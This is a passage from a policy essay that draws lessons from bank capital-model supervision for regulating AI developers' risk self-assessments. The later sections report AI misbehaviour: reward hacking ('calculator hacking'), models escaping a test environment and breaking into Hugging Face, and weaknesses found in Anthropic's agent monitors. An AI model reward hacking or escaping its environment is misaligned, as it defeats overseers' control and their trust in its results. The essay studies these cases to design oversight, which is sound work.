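That minimum does little to stop a bank from choosing which desks use its own models. In the earlier example, a bank has ten desks, each needing $30 million under its own model or $50 million under the formula. If only one desk uses a model, it accounts for $30 million of a $480 million total, or about 6%. If two do, they account for $60 million of $460 million, or 13%. The bank can therefore meet the minimum by modelling any two desks.

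A bank must also explain in writing why it nominated some desks for modelling and left out others, and it may not leave a desk out because of that desk's capital requirement, according to the trading rules published by BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. But a supervisor may find it hard to prove why a bank left a desk out, since a desk whose capital requirement the bank dislikes may also have poor data. British banks have not yet worked under the desk-level rules, because the UK has delayed them until January 1, 2028, according to Grant Thornton's *Basel 3.1 the Leeds Reforms update market risk rules*.

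### Why the EU loosened the duty to model

Some selection is desirable. A bank with records of thousands of failed home loans can estimate the risk of home loans well, but it probably can't do the same for power stations if it has financed only a dozen. If the law makes the bank model both, nobody should rely on its estimate for the power stations.

The EU accepted this argument in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to its preamble, the financial crisis showed that banks had been using models on portfolios with too little data. A bank can now use models for one class of lending, such as home loans, without having to model the others. Once it models part of a class, it must generally model the rest, though it can ask to leave out immaterial parts.

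The four portfolios in the table belong to four different classes under the new law, so a bank seeking permission for the first time could apply for home loans and credit cards alone, and hold $360 million. The EU is also phasing in an overall minimum of 72.5% of the formula's total, but that would not affect this bank, because $360 million is 90% of the formula's $400 million.

The EU also relaxed the rules on returning to the formula. Until July 10, 2027, a bank that already had permission can make one request to return for one or more classes. It must give six months' notice, and the supervisor has three months to object. The supervisor can refuse if the bank is exploiting differences between the rules, but a fall in required capital does not by itself prove that.

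Supervisors sometimes encourage banks to give up models. In March the European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, urged them to focus their models on strategic loan portfolios. It wants them to use the formula where a model covers a small portfolio, rests on limited data or costs a lot to maintain.

Britain has kept more of the old approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, still requires a bank to model all its lending unless it has permission not to. A bank can leave out a whole class of loans on any one of three grounds: the formula does not require significantly less capital than a model would, the bank cannot reasonably model the loans, or the class makes up less than 5% of the group's credit risk. In the example, the bank could not easily use the first ground for project finance, because the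 formula requires $100 million and the model $130 million, but it might still argue that it can't model those loans reliably.

One respondent asked the Authority to use the ability to model as the main test for returning to the formula. The Authority refused because it feared banks would switch approaches over time to minimise their capital.

### Where regulators banned models

For some risks, regulators have removed the choice. The Basel Committee's 2016 proposal would have banned internal models for shareholdings and for loans to banks and very large companies. Central Banking's *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling* defines very large companies as those with assets above €50 billion. The European Union has now adopted the ban on models for shareholdings, with a transition period for banks that already had permission to use them.

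The EU's unusual reason was that banks assess shares mostly from public data, so differences between their capital requirements for shares have no justification. Regulators rely on a firm's assessment because the firm knows something that others don't, and banks have no such advantage here.

For operational risk, such as fraud, the EU replaced all earlier approaches with a single formula, partly because banks' models had become too varied to compare. For loans to other banks and large companies, it followed the Committee's final rules and banned only banks' own estimates of how much they would lose in a default.

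### How much banks exploit the choice

It is hard to establish how far banks choose models selectively. The preamble to the EU's 2024 law cites an analysis, done after the financial crisis, which found that internal models tended to understate risk, especially for certain kinds of lending. The preamble adds that models give lower capital requirements on average than the formula does for the same loans.

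Selective use would produce that average, but there are at least two other explanations. The formula may be deliberately cautious, as the preamble describes it, or the models may be too optimistic even on portfolios that the bank had to include. To distinguish selection from these explanations, a researcher would need to know what the models would have required for the portfolios that banks left on the formula. Supervisors could estimate this from the credit ratings and past losses that the EBA suggested.

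Researchers could also study the question using the EU's temporary exit rule, by comparing the classes that banks drop before July 2027 with those they keep. If banks mostly drop classes where the model requires more capital than the formula, they are probably choosing the approach that requires less capital. If they mostly drop classes with few failed loans, regardless of which approach requires less capital, they are probably choosing by the quality of their data.

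### How the problem changes with AI

The bank in the table ends up short of capital because it loses the extra $30 million that the formula required for home loans. That money had made up for the missing $30 million for project finance, since a bank can use the same capital against either loss. AI precautions don't offset each other in this way. An unnecessarily strict filter on biology questions does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. If the default obligations for loss of control are too weak, they remain so whether or not the developer has permission to assess biological risk.

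This weakens the case for making AI developers assess either all risks or none. How strict the default obligations are in the hardest domains matters more, because a developer is likely to remain under those obligations where its own assessment would be alarming.

Suppose the default obligation for automated AI research is a 14-day wait before a new model can help to build the next one, but the developer's staff privately think 60 days would be prudent. The developer would wait 60 days if it had to follow its own assessment, but if it can choose the default instead, it waits 14 days and still complies with the rules.

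Developers could also choose which domain a risk is counted under. If a regulator relied on a developer's own assessments for known diseases but not for newly designed ones, the developer could classify an unfavorable test result under known diseases. It could also classify a danger that belongs to two domains, such as a model hacking out of its network, under whichever one its permission covers.

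The choice of method may be the easiest to exploit. Suppose a developer has three methods, each equally likely to overstate or understate a risk, with independent errors. If it commits to one in advance, its answer has a 50% chance of being too low. If it tries all three and reports the lowest answer, that chance rises to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). In practice, methods share staff and data, so their errors are probably related and the effect is smaller.

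Selection can also happen within a single method, as when Anthropic followed up only the staff survey answers that implied more risk. A one-sided check like this can lower the estimated risk even if everyone answers honestly.

### What an AI regulator could do

A regulator can deal with most boundary problems by defining the risk domains itself. Banks propose their own trading desks for the supervisor to approve, but a desk is a real group of traders. AI risk domains are only categories, so each developer could draw them to suit its results. The regulator's list would need a rule for dangers that fit no domain, since new dangers will appear faster than officials can revise the list.

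The banking exception for small exposures would be dangerous if applied to AI developers, because questions about biological weapons might make up one in 100,000 of a model's conversations and still account for most of its catastrophic risk.

All-or-nothing permission would prevent a developer from choosing among domains, but it would also push developers to write confident assessments of risks they barely understand, as the EU found with banks that had little data. After a failure in one domain, the regulator would have to withdraw permission in every domain, which is the problem separate permissions were meant to solve.

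A better rule would let a developer leave a domain out of its permission but make it follow the stricter of the default obligations and its own findings. The developer in the example would then have to wait 60 days. This resembles the British test of whether the formula sets a significantly lower capital requirement than a model would. Under this rule, however, a developer could avoid the longer wait by not studying the question, so the regulator would also have to require a minimum set of tests in every domain, including those left out of the permission.

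Restrictions on returning to the default obligations are probably more important for AI than for banks. As models become more capable, a developer's own assessments may become more alarming, and the developer would then gain by switching back just as the risk rose. But a developer that has stopped trusting its method should be able to abandon it without six months' notice. The regulator could allow an immediate return if the developer kept any stricter precautions its last assessment called for until the regulator agreed to lift them.

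A regulator could limit developers' choice of methods by making them name their method before they see any results and report every method they tried. In March the ECB announced a further safeguard for banks that change their models. From October 1, 2026, it would let a bank start using a revised model soon after submitting a complete application. Until the ECB had investigated, however, the new risk weights, which determine required capital, could not fall below 98% of the old ones. If the bank was extending a model to more loans, the risk weights could not fall at all. Similarly, a regulator could let an AI developer adopt a new test immediately but require it to keep its existing precautions until the regulator had examined the test. If the test showed a higher risk, the developer would have to act on it straight away.

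The regulator would also have to look beyond what developers submit. More than 90% of the ECB's 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025 followed requests from banks, so the banks' plans largely determined which models it investigated. The ECB now intends to concentrate on models with unusual results or likely weaknesses. An AI regulator might likewise concentrate on domains for which a developer has conspicuously not sought permission.

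A ban on self-assessment makes most sense for the domains that are least understood, perhaps loss of control or automated research. But the EU was able to ban banks' own models of operational risk because it had a formula to replace them, based on the size of the bank's business. No comparable formula exists for loss of control, so a ban there would leave the developer with either no precautions or arbitrary ones.

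The partial ban on modelling loans to large companies may be easier to copy. A developer could measure how much its model helps a novice make a biological weapon, because it can test this. The regulator would set the number of people assumed to be trying, about which the developer has no special knowledge. The developer could then no longer lower its risk estimate by assuming that almost nobody would attempt an attack.

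## Penalties before revocation

A regulator that finds a faulty assessment can make the permission more expensive or more restrictive before withdrawing it. Bank supervisors have done this since the 1990s with a traffic-light system that sets extra capital requirements based on a bank's count of exceptions. The system applies to the bank's combined trading and works alongside the tests that decide whether each desk may use a model.

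### The traffic-light system

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted banks into green, yellow and red zones by their number of exceptions over the past 250 trading days. A bank multiplied its model's risk figure by at least three to get its required capital, and too many exceptions raised the multiplier. The current rules keep the same boundaries, call the middle zone amber, and set the minimum multiplier at 1.50.

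| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase over green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The current multipliers are half the old ones, but they apply to a stricter measure of risk, based on the average of the worst losses in a period of market stress. The penalties are the same proportion of the base requirement as before. If a bank's risk figure averages $100 million, it needs $150 million of capital with four exceptions, $170 million with five and $200 million with ten. The largest increase, $20 million, comes with the fifth exception, when the evidence against the model is weakest. The tenth adds only $8 million.

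The Committee meant each increase to bring a poor model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses stay within the model's value-at-risk on only 98% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile loss is about 1.13 times the 98th, and 1.13 × 1.50 is 1.70. The same calculation for ten exceptions, or 96% of days, gives 1.99. The Committee also cited fat tails, meaning that extreme losses occur more often than a bell curve predicts, as a reason for larger increases. But every multiplier in its current table is within 0.02 of the bell-curve result, so the penalty may be too small for a bank whose losses have fat tails.

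### False alarms and missed errors

The zone boundaries come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of exceptions if the days are independent. For a model with a chance *p* of an exception each day:

*Chance of exactly n exceptions = 250! ÷ (n! × (250 − n)!) × pⁿ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ⁿ*

An accurate model has *p* = 0.01, so its chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. Its chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five chances add up to 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions.

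The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets the start of the amber zone at the lowest number of exceptions that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. An accurate model has an 89.22% chance of four or fewer exceptions and a 95.88% chance of five or fewer, so amber starts at five. Red starts at ten, where the chance reaches 99.99%. The false alarm rate for accurate models is 10.8%, rather than 5%, because a bank with exactly five exceptions is already in the amber zone.

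A stricter boundary catches more bad models but also penalises more good ones:

| Supervisor acts at | Accurate models wrongly flagged | Models with 98% coverage missed | Models with 97% coverage missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone in about 44% of years. Even 97% coverage is a serious error, because under a bell curve it means value-at-risk is about a fifth too low.

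No single boundary keeps both kinds of error low, so the Committee uses three zones. A bank in the amber zone may well have a good model. Suppose 90% of models are accurate and the rest have 98% coverage. The chance of exactly five exceptions is 6.7% for an accurate model and 17.7% for a model with 98% coverage. About 77% of banks with exactly five exceptions would then have accurate models, because accurate models are so much more common. A moderate capital increase is easier to justify on such evidence than a ban.

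### What the supervisor decides

The supervisor has the least choice in the red zone, where the current rules require it to raise the multiplier automatically or allow it to stop the bank from using the model. In the amber zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier, using the table as a guide to the size of the increase, and can consider withdrawing permission if the model has severe basic faults. A green result normally brings no increase, though the supervisor can raise the multiplier for weaknesses in the bank's risk management.

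The 1996 framework put the burden of proof in the middle zone on the bank, which could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound. The Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". It therefore told banks to explain every exception, and grouped the possible causes by how much they reflected on the model:

- The bank's systems may record its positions wrongly, for example by misreporting those of an overseas office. The Committee considered such basic faults potentially the most serious.
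- The model may be too crude, perhaps because it groups bonds into too few maturities. Every model has some of this trouble, but a bank that has more than others should pay the increase.
- Markets may have moved in a way that almost no model would have predicted. This does not necessarily mean that the model needs redesigning.
- Traders may have lost money on positions they took after the bank calculated that day's risk.

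The size of the loss matters too. A loss of $30 million against a value-at-risk of $10 million is more worrying than a loss of $10.1 million, although each counts as one exception.

### The surcharge for amber desks

For desks in the amber zone of the attribution test, the bank pays a surcharge under MAR33, the chapter of the Basel rules on calculating capital from models. The calculation uses all the desks in the green and amber zones together:

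*Surcharge = k × (capital under the formula − capital under the models), or zero if that is negative*

*k = 0.5 × formula capital of amber desks ÷ formula capital of green and amber desks*

At the bank with ten desks, each desk needs $30 million under its model and $50 million under the standardised approach, ignoring any offsetting between desks. If three desks are amber, *k* is 0.5 × 150 ÷ 500, or 0.15. The gap between the two totals is $500 million − $300 million, so the surcharge is 0.15 × $200 million, or $30 million. If the three desks lost their permission instead, the bank would need $60 million more, which is twice the amber surcharge.

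The halfway result depends on the desks being alike, because the surcharge is based on the bank's total gap rather than the amber desk's own. Suppose only one desk is amber, and its model requires $45 million instead of $30 million. The models' total is then $315 million, *k* is 0.05, and the surcharge is 0.05 × $185 million, or $9.25 million. Moving that desk to the formula would add only $5 million, so the bank would be better off if the desk failed outright.

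Bankers who simulated the draft version of the amber zone told Risk.net that it was too narrow to prevent sudden jumps in capital (*Amber zone in new P&L test ‘almost useless’, say banks*).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) would suspend the capital effects of failing the desk test behind the surcharge from January 1, 2027 to the end of 2029, though banks would still calculate the test. The Commission's reasons are that desks can fail without having a deficient model, and that other jurisdictions have made the test non-binding. The act had not entered into force as of August 3, according to Lovegrove, Born and Vester (2026).

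### The exceptions of March 2020

When COVID-19 reached Europe and America, markets fell so fast that many banks had several exceptions within weeks. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a Federal Reserve study, reports that the nine most important American banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. Without intervention, the multipliers would have raised required capital by $3.3 billion across the American banks affected.

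American regulators prevented this. They first let certain banks keep their multiplier from December 31, 2019, because finding the root cause of the exceptions might take more time, according to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). They later excluded every exception from March 6 to March 27.

To see whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues tested several standard models on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best one, which adjusted quickly to changes in volatility, had six exceptions in the quarter. Models based on the past year's price changes had nine, and the worst model had eleven. Banks had much more complicated portfolios and had still done about as well as the best standard model, so Abboud and colleagues mainly blamed the markets.

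The comparison leaves some doubt about the banks' models. Banks had often set value-at-risk too high before the crash, which may have reduced their exceptions in March. Abboud and colleagues also cite other research that found desk-level models were slow to take in new information during the crash. A supervisor could reasonably have waived the penalty but required faster updates, as the 1996 framework suggested for such a sudden change in markets.

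British regulators let the multiplier rise but allowed banks to offset the increase with an equal cut to a separate capital charge for risks that value-at-risk leaves out (Bank of England, *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020). The European Central Bank temporarily lowered a different multiplier, which supervisors set to compensate for possible underestimates of risk. In a forum discussion of that decision, *Current event ECB temporarily allows lower capital requirements for market risk*, one contributor thought the higher requirements were justified because markets were so unstable.

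That objection has some force. Even if no bank had a worse model than its rivals, all of them had underestimated their losses. American regulators granted relief because they thought the exceptions might reflect unusual market conditions rather than faulty models. The Bank of England wanted to keep capital requirements from rising automatically in a crisis. Such increases can make market stress worse, as Abboud and colleagues explain. Neither reason applies well to AI. Suppose a new way of prompting models reveals that every developer's biological tests missed the same dangerous ability. A regulator would have little reason to fine any one developer but a strong reason to require more precautions from all of them.

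### A graduated scale for AI developers

New York and Illinois already allow larger fines for repeat violations, but a developer that pays one can keep using the same assessment method. Graduated penalties under a self-assessment permission would instead reduce, in steps, how much the regulator relies on the developer.

Suppose reviewers find that a developer has moderately understated how much its models help with biological weapons. The regulator could tighten its biology permission in several ways:

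| Measure | Invented example | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent reports | Every two months instead of six | Models change faster than the assessments |
| Compulsory outside replication | Another team must repeat the main tests before the developer can rely on them | The developer may have run or interpreted the tests badly |
| Wider safety margins | Strict safeguards apply once a model solves 35% of test tasks, instead of 50% | Tests fail to bring out all of a model's abilities |
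| Narrower scope | The permission covers access through a filtered website, but not downloadable models | The assessment is sound in some settings only |
| Shorter permission period | The permission ends after six months instead of two years unless the regulator renews it | The developer has changed its method but not yet shown that the change works |

These measures need not follow a fixed order, because they correct different faults. More frequent reports do little good if the same team keeps using the same biased test. Replication is probably the best early response in most cases, since it protects against the developer's error and gives the regulator evidence of how serious it is. The Basel Committee similarly tells supervisors to encourage a bank in the amber zone to provide more information before the supervisors act. Under a shorter permission period, the developer must prove that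 its method now works or lose the permission.

The regulator also needs a rule for lifting the measures. A bank's exceptions drop out of the count after 12 months, by which time its model has been tested on another 250 trading days. An AI developer might finish only two or three assessments in a year, so a year without a known mistake would be much weaker evidence. The regulator could instead lift the measures after outsiders had confirmed, say, three assessments in a row.

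### Why a multiplier does not fit a decision to release

Bank capital is measured in dollars, so a supervisor can ask a bank to hold 13% more of it. The extra capital absorbs losses from any cause, including those the bank's risk model missed. An AI developer's assessment often ends in a decision to release a model or hold it back, which a regulator can't increase by a percentage.

If a regulator penalized a developer by multiplying the risk estimate behind a decision, the decision would often stay the same. Suppose a developer may release a model if the annual chance of a catastrophe is below 2 in 100,000, and it estimates 1 in 100,000. A multiplier of 1.7 leaves the estimate below the limit, so the developer can still release the model, while a multiplier of 2.1 blocks the release. The smaller multiplier adds no protection, even if the true chance is 20 in 100,000. The EU's Code of Practice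 also allows conclusions such as "moderate", which cannot be multiplied.

The size of the multiplier would also be hard to justify. The Basel Committee could calculate 1.70 because it knew that a bell curve's 99th percentile is about 13% further from the mean than its 98th. Nobody knows the distribution of errors in estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, and those estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred as easily as by 13%.

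A regulator can adjust some AI precautions as gradually as capital requirements. It can lengthen a waiting period from 14 days to 30, admit 1,000 vetted users before a general release, or double the hours that testers spend attacking a safeguard. But these precautions limit particular dangers, whereas capital can absorb losses whatever their cause. Doubling the testers' hours, for example, does not help if they are looking for the wrong kind of attack.

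### When one failure could be irreversible

Critics of gradual penalties can point out that a bank normally survives its exceptions, so a supervisor can raise the multiplier after five bad days and wait to see whether five more follow. With AI, a single failure might kill thousands of people, and a developer that has published its model's weights cannot get them back. If the regulator first responds to a faulty assessment of biological risk by asking for more reports, the developer may release another dangerous model before the next report arrives.

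The threshold table supports part of this argument. If missing a bad assessment is far worse than a false alarm, the regulator should act on weaker evidence. In banking, it might act at three exceptions instead of five, which would cut the share of 98% models it misses from 43.9% to 12.2%. But it would also flag 45.7% of accurate models. If it revoked permission every time, nearly half of the careful firms would lose it each year, and the regulator would soon come under pressure to stop. It can act this early only if its first response is one careful firms can tolerate.

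Defenders of a graduated scale can add that it lets the regulator act before anyone is hurt, since reviewers can find errors in a developer's tests before a release. The regulator can also skip steps, as bank supervisors can when a bank's model has severe basic faults, and some failures should end a permission at once. Developers may also be more willing to report a small mistake if they know that the penalty will be an outside replication rather than the loss of the whole permission.

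This is a good reply for decisions that a developer can reverse. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict access within hours, although it cannot undo harm that a user has already done or recall instructions the model has already given. The regulator can therefore usually let the service continue while outsiders repeat the tests. The critics are right about the publication of weights. In that case, the regulator should suspend the developer's right to rely on its own assessment as soon as a serious doubt arises, and choose among the milder measures only after outsiders have investigated. A false alarm would delay publication by some weeks or months, but the effects of a missed error would be permanent.

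## How to check risk assessments when catastrophes are too rare to count

A regulator can penalise a bad assessment only if it can tell that the assessment is bad. Bank supervisors check banks' risk models by counting exceptions over 250 trading days. But an AI developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 a year will probably see no catastrophe for decades, even if the real chance is one in 100.

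Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials, and it never happens. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A model-year is one AI model in use for one year. By the statistical rule of three, developers would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than one per 1,000 model-years. With 30 frontier models in use at any time, that would take a century.

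A short record without a catastrophe is almost useless for checking a risk assessment. The chance of ten model-years without a catastrophe is 99% if the true risk is one in 1,000 per model-year, and 90% if it is one in 100. A regulator that initially considered the two risks equally likely would end up 52% confident in the lower one.

A test can record no failures because it had too few trials, not because the system is safe. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model used software tools that failed at random at chosen rates. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 test conditions produced a failure. With 50 trials per condition and a failure rate of one in 1,000, a condition has a 95% chance of producing no failures, so the zeros came from the size of the experiment rather than from anything the model did.

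### Why new models break the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same *p*. Suppose developers collect 3,000 clean model-years, but 2,900 of them come from older models that lacked the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon. Only the other 100 are evidence about models that can help, and they give an upper bound of about 3% a year, 30 times the 0.1% that the full record would give if every trial had the same *p*.

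The trials must also be independent. If one new way of prompting defeats the safeguards of all 30 models in use, those models are closer to one trial than to 30. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task, cautions that these certificates hold only under modelling assumptions that audits don't test. Changing those assumptions can change a certified limit a lot.

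### Loans that almost never default

Banks have the same difficulty with loans to governments, other banks and very safe companies, where years can pass without a default. A bank that estimated the chance of default from its record alone would put it at zero.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the upper bound as the estimate. They also found a way to make it less extreme. If the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly, the safest grade can't be riskier than the grades below it, so a clean record in the lower grades also counts in favour of the safest. Their example has three grades and no defaults in a year:

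| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers counted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 100 | 800 (A, B and C) | 0.37% |
| B | 400 | 700 (B and C) | 0.43% |
| C (riskiest) | 300 | 300 (C only) | 0.99% |

On its own record of 100 borrowers, grade A would have a bound of 2.95%.

The answer depends heavily on choices that the data can't settle. At 50% confidence the bound for grade A is 0.09%, and at 99.9% it is 0.86%. Borrowers also tend to default together in a recession, so one good year is weaker evidence than the table implies. When Pluto and Tasche allowed for this, using the lowest correlation in the Basel rules for company loans, the 95% bound for grade C rose from 0.99% to 2.78%. Even so, the method is widely used, according to *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023).

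An AI regulator could use the upper bound but would gain little from the pooling. Pluto and Tasche use the record of riskier borrowers to estimate the risk of safer ones, but not the other way round. A developer usually wants the reverse, because its long record comes from weaker models and the regulator needs to assess the newest and most capable one. Like grade C, that model can be assessed only on its own record.

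### The end of operational-risk models

Under the older Basel rules, a bank could use its own model of operational risk, which includes fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, to estimate a yearly loss so large that it should happen only once in 1,000 years. Many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*).

In an example from an American bank, a standard type of model fitted the data for a single category of loss about equally well with three different settings, which implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. More data on ordinary losses didn't solve this problem. A group of 65 firms had pooled records of some 350,000 losses above €20,000, but required capital depended mostly on the single worst event a bank might suffer. An AI developer with thousands of reports of minor incidents could have much the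 same problem.

Banks also had to ask experts to imagine losses that had not happened yet. American supervisors feared that banks would understate the losses in these scenarios, and banks widely believed that the scenarios could raise their required capital but never lower it. An AI regulator could make this an explicit rule, so that a judgement nobody can check may add precautions but not remove any. Ames and colleagues object that such a rule gives a firm no credit for improving its controls. This is fair, but a regulator could give credit for improvements that outsiders can test.

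The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) explains that the Committee decided to abolish banks' own models of operational risk because they were complex and because banks built them so differently that nobody could compare the results, which eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), which confirmed the decision, added that capital requirements had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that losses such as fines for misconduct are hard to predict with models.

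The replacement is a formula based on a measure of the bank's income and on its own losses over ten years. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the version proposed that year and found that it didn't respond properly when a bank's risks changed. The Committee therefore gave up some sensitivity to risk to get a number that supervisors could check.

### Splitting the claim into parts

A catastrophe estimate usually depends on several smaller claims, and outsiders can test some of them. Suppose a developer argues that its model will face 20 serious attempts at biological misuse a year, that 1% will get past the safeguards, and that 0.5% of those will end in a catastrophe:

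*20 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 a year*

Testers can check the 1% figure within weeks, because 300 failed attacks in a row would support it. Nobody can check the 0.5% figure in the same way, and if the true figure is 5%, the risk is one in 100. Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably better than average at the later steps too. The 0.5% figure could therefore be too low for them even if it is right for attackers as a whole.

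How much a successful check is worth therefore depends on which part of the argument it tests, and on how uncertain the rest remains.

### Predicting abilities before testing them

Before testing a new model, a developer could tell the regulator that it is 90% confident the model will solve between 40 and 55 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks. If about nine in ten such ranges contain the result, the developer probably understands how its models' abilities grow. It has to register each range in advance because almost anyone can explain a score afterwards.

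*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers tried to predict when a language model in training would develop induction heads, internal mechanisms that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In the 30 training runs used for calibration, the Spearman correlation was 0.977. The method then passed a blind test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand. It also gave no false alarms in 18 runs where they had deliberately prevented the model from gaining the ability. However, by the exact version of the rule of three, 18 runs without a false alarm only rule out a false-alarm rate above about 15%.

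The same project also had failures in a simpler system, with 466 training runs. A forecast calibrated in one setting did not carry over to others, and one family of signals that had looked very strong failed its registered test.

This bears only weakly on catastrophic risk, because continuing a pattern is very different from designing a weapon. Public records are also poorly suited to scoring forecasts about frontier models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the evidence, because benchmarks and testing procedures kept changing and few records linked a model's abilities to the computing power behind it. A regulator would have to make developers keep the test and its conditions the same between the forecast and the result.

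### How often safeguards fail

Testers can attack a safeguard thousands of times, so its failure rate is much easier to measure than the rate of catastrophes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which failure rates a test with no failures can rule out. AdvBench, a common test set, has 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, which is useful evidence against a rate of 1%. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing the whole set. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

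Many test requests are also reworded copies of one another. If they come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of just 0.1, 520 requests provide roughly as much information as 150 independent ones.

A skilled attack can provide more evidence than a long list of requests. Suppose a team of experts breaks weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguards are weak fall to a ninth of their previous value. With a fixed list, it would take about 4,400 requests without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But the 90% figure also needs evidence, which means trying the attack on a system already known to be weak. Kaur finds that developers often build such systems for comparison but almost never publish the results.

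Testers can also measure the steps that lead to a failure. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes scoring how close a conversation has come to a safety violation and estimating the chance of moving from each stage to the next. If a failure takes four steps, and each has a 10% chance of happening once the previous one has, the failure rate is one in 10,000, but testers can estimate the chance of each step from a few hundred trials. This works only if failures develop through the measured stages.

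A safeguard's failure rate is the check that bears most directly on the risk of misuse, because it is one of the numbers multiplied to estimate that risk. Regulators often couldn't use it today because developers leave out the numbers of failures and trials. In nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate that gave both counts exactly.

### Predicted and observed misbehaviour

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used an automated grader to count the bad replies and predict the rate after release, then later ran the same grader on real conversations with the released model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations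 in all, from August 2025 to March 2026.

Across 60 comparisons, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. In the 13 such cases where a comparison was possible, it was right 12 times, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right seven times.

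Those figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way for the model to earn reward in training without doing the task properly. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix.

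The researchers finalized these predictions before seeing GPT-5.4's results, but they had changed their method after the model became public. A regulator would want to have the forecast before the model's release.

This is probably the best current evidence that a developer can predict how a model will behave with ordinary users, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The study left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, and it graded a single reply at a time, whereas a catastrophe might take an agent hundreds of steps. The samples are also too small to reliably include very rare events. OpenAI calculates that an event needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, an event just below that rate could happen nearly 3,000 times daily.

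### Repeating the developer's work

A government institute could repeat a developer's tests with its own staff, which would catch badly run tests and selective reporting. Britain's AI Security Institute can do so only with the developer's cooperation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two private reviews in 2026 that give some idea of what outsiders could find with good access.

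In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

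Neither review repeated a full risk assessment. The Anthropic review is good evidence that the company's understanding of its own monitoring was incomplete, but a regulator can't tell from several weaknesses found in three weeks how many remain. It would be more reassuring if another reviewer looked for a month and found nothing new.

A successful replication is strong evidence that the developer measured something properly but very little evidence that it measured the right thing, because two teams can get the same result when they start from the same mistaken idea of how an attack would happen.

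### Scoring experts on nearer events

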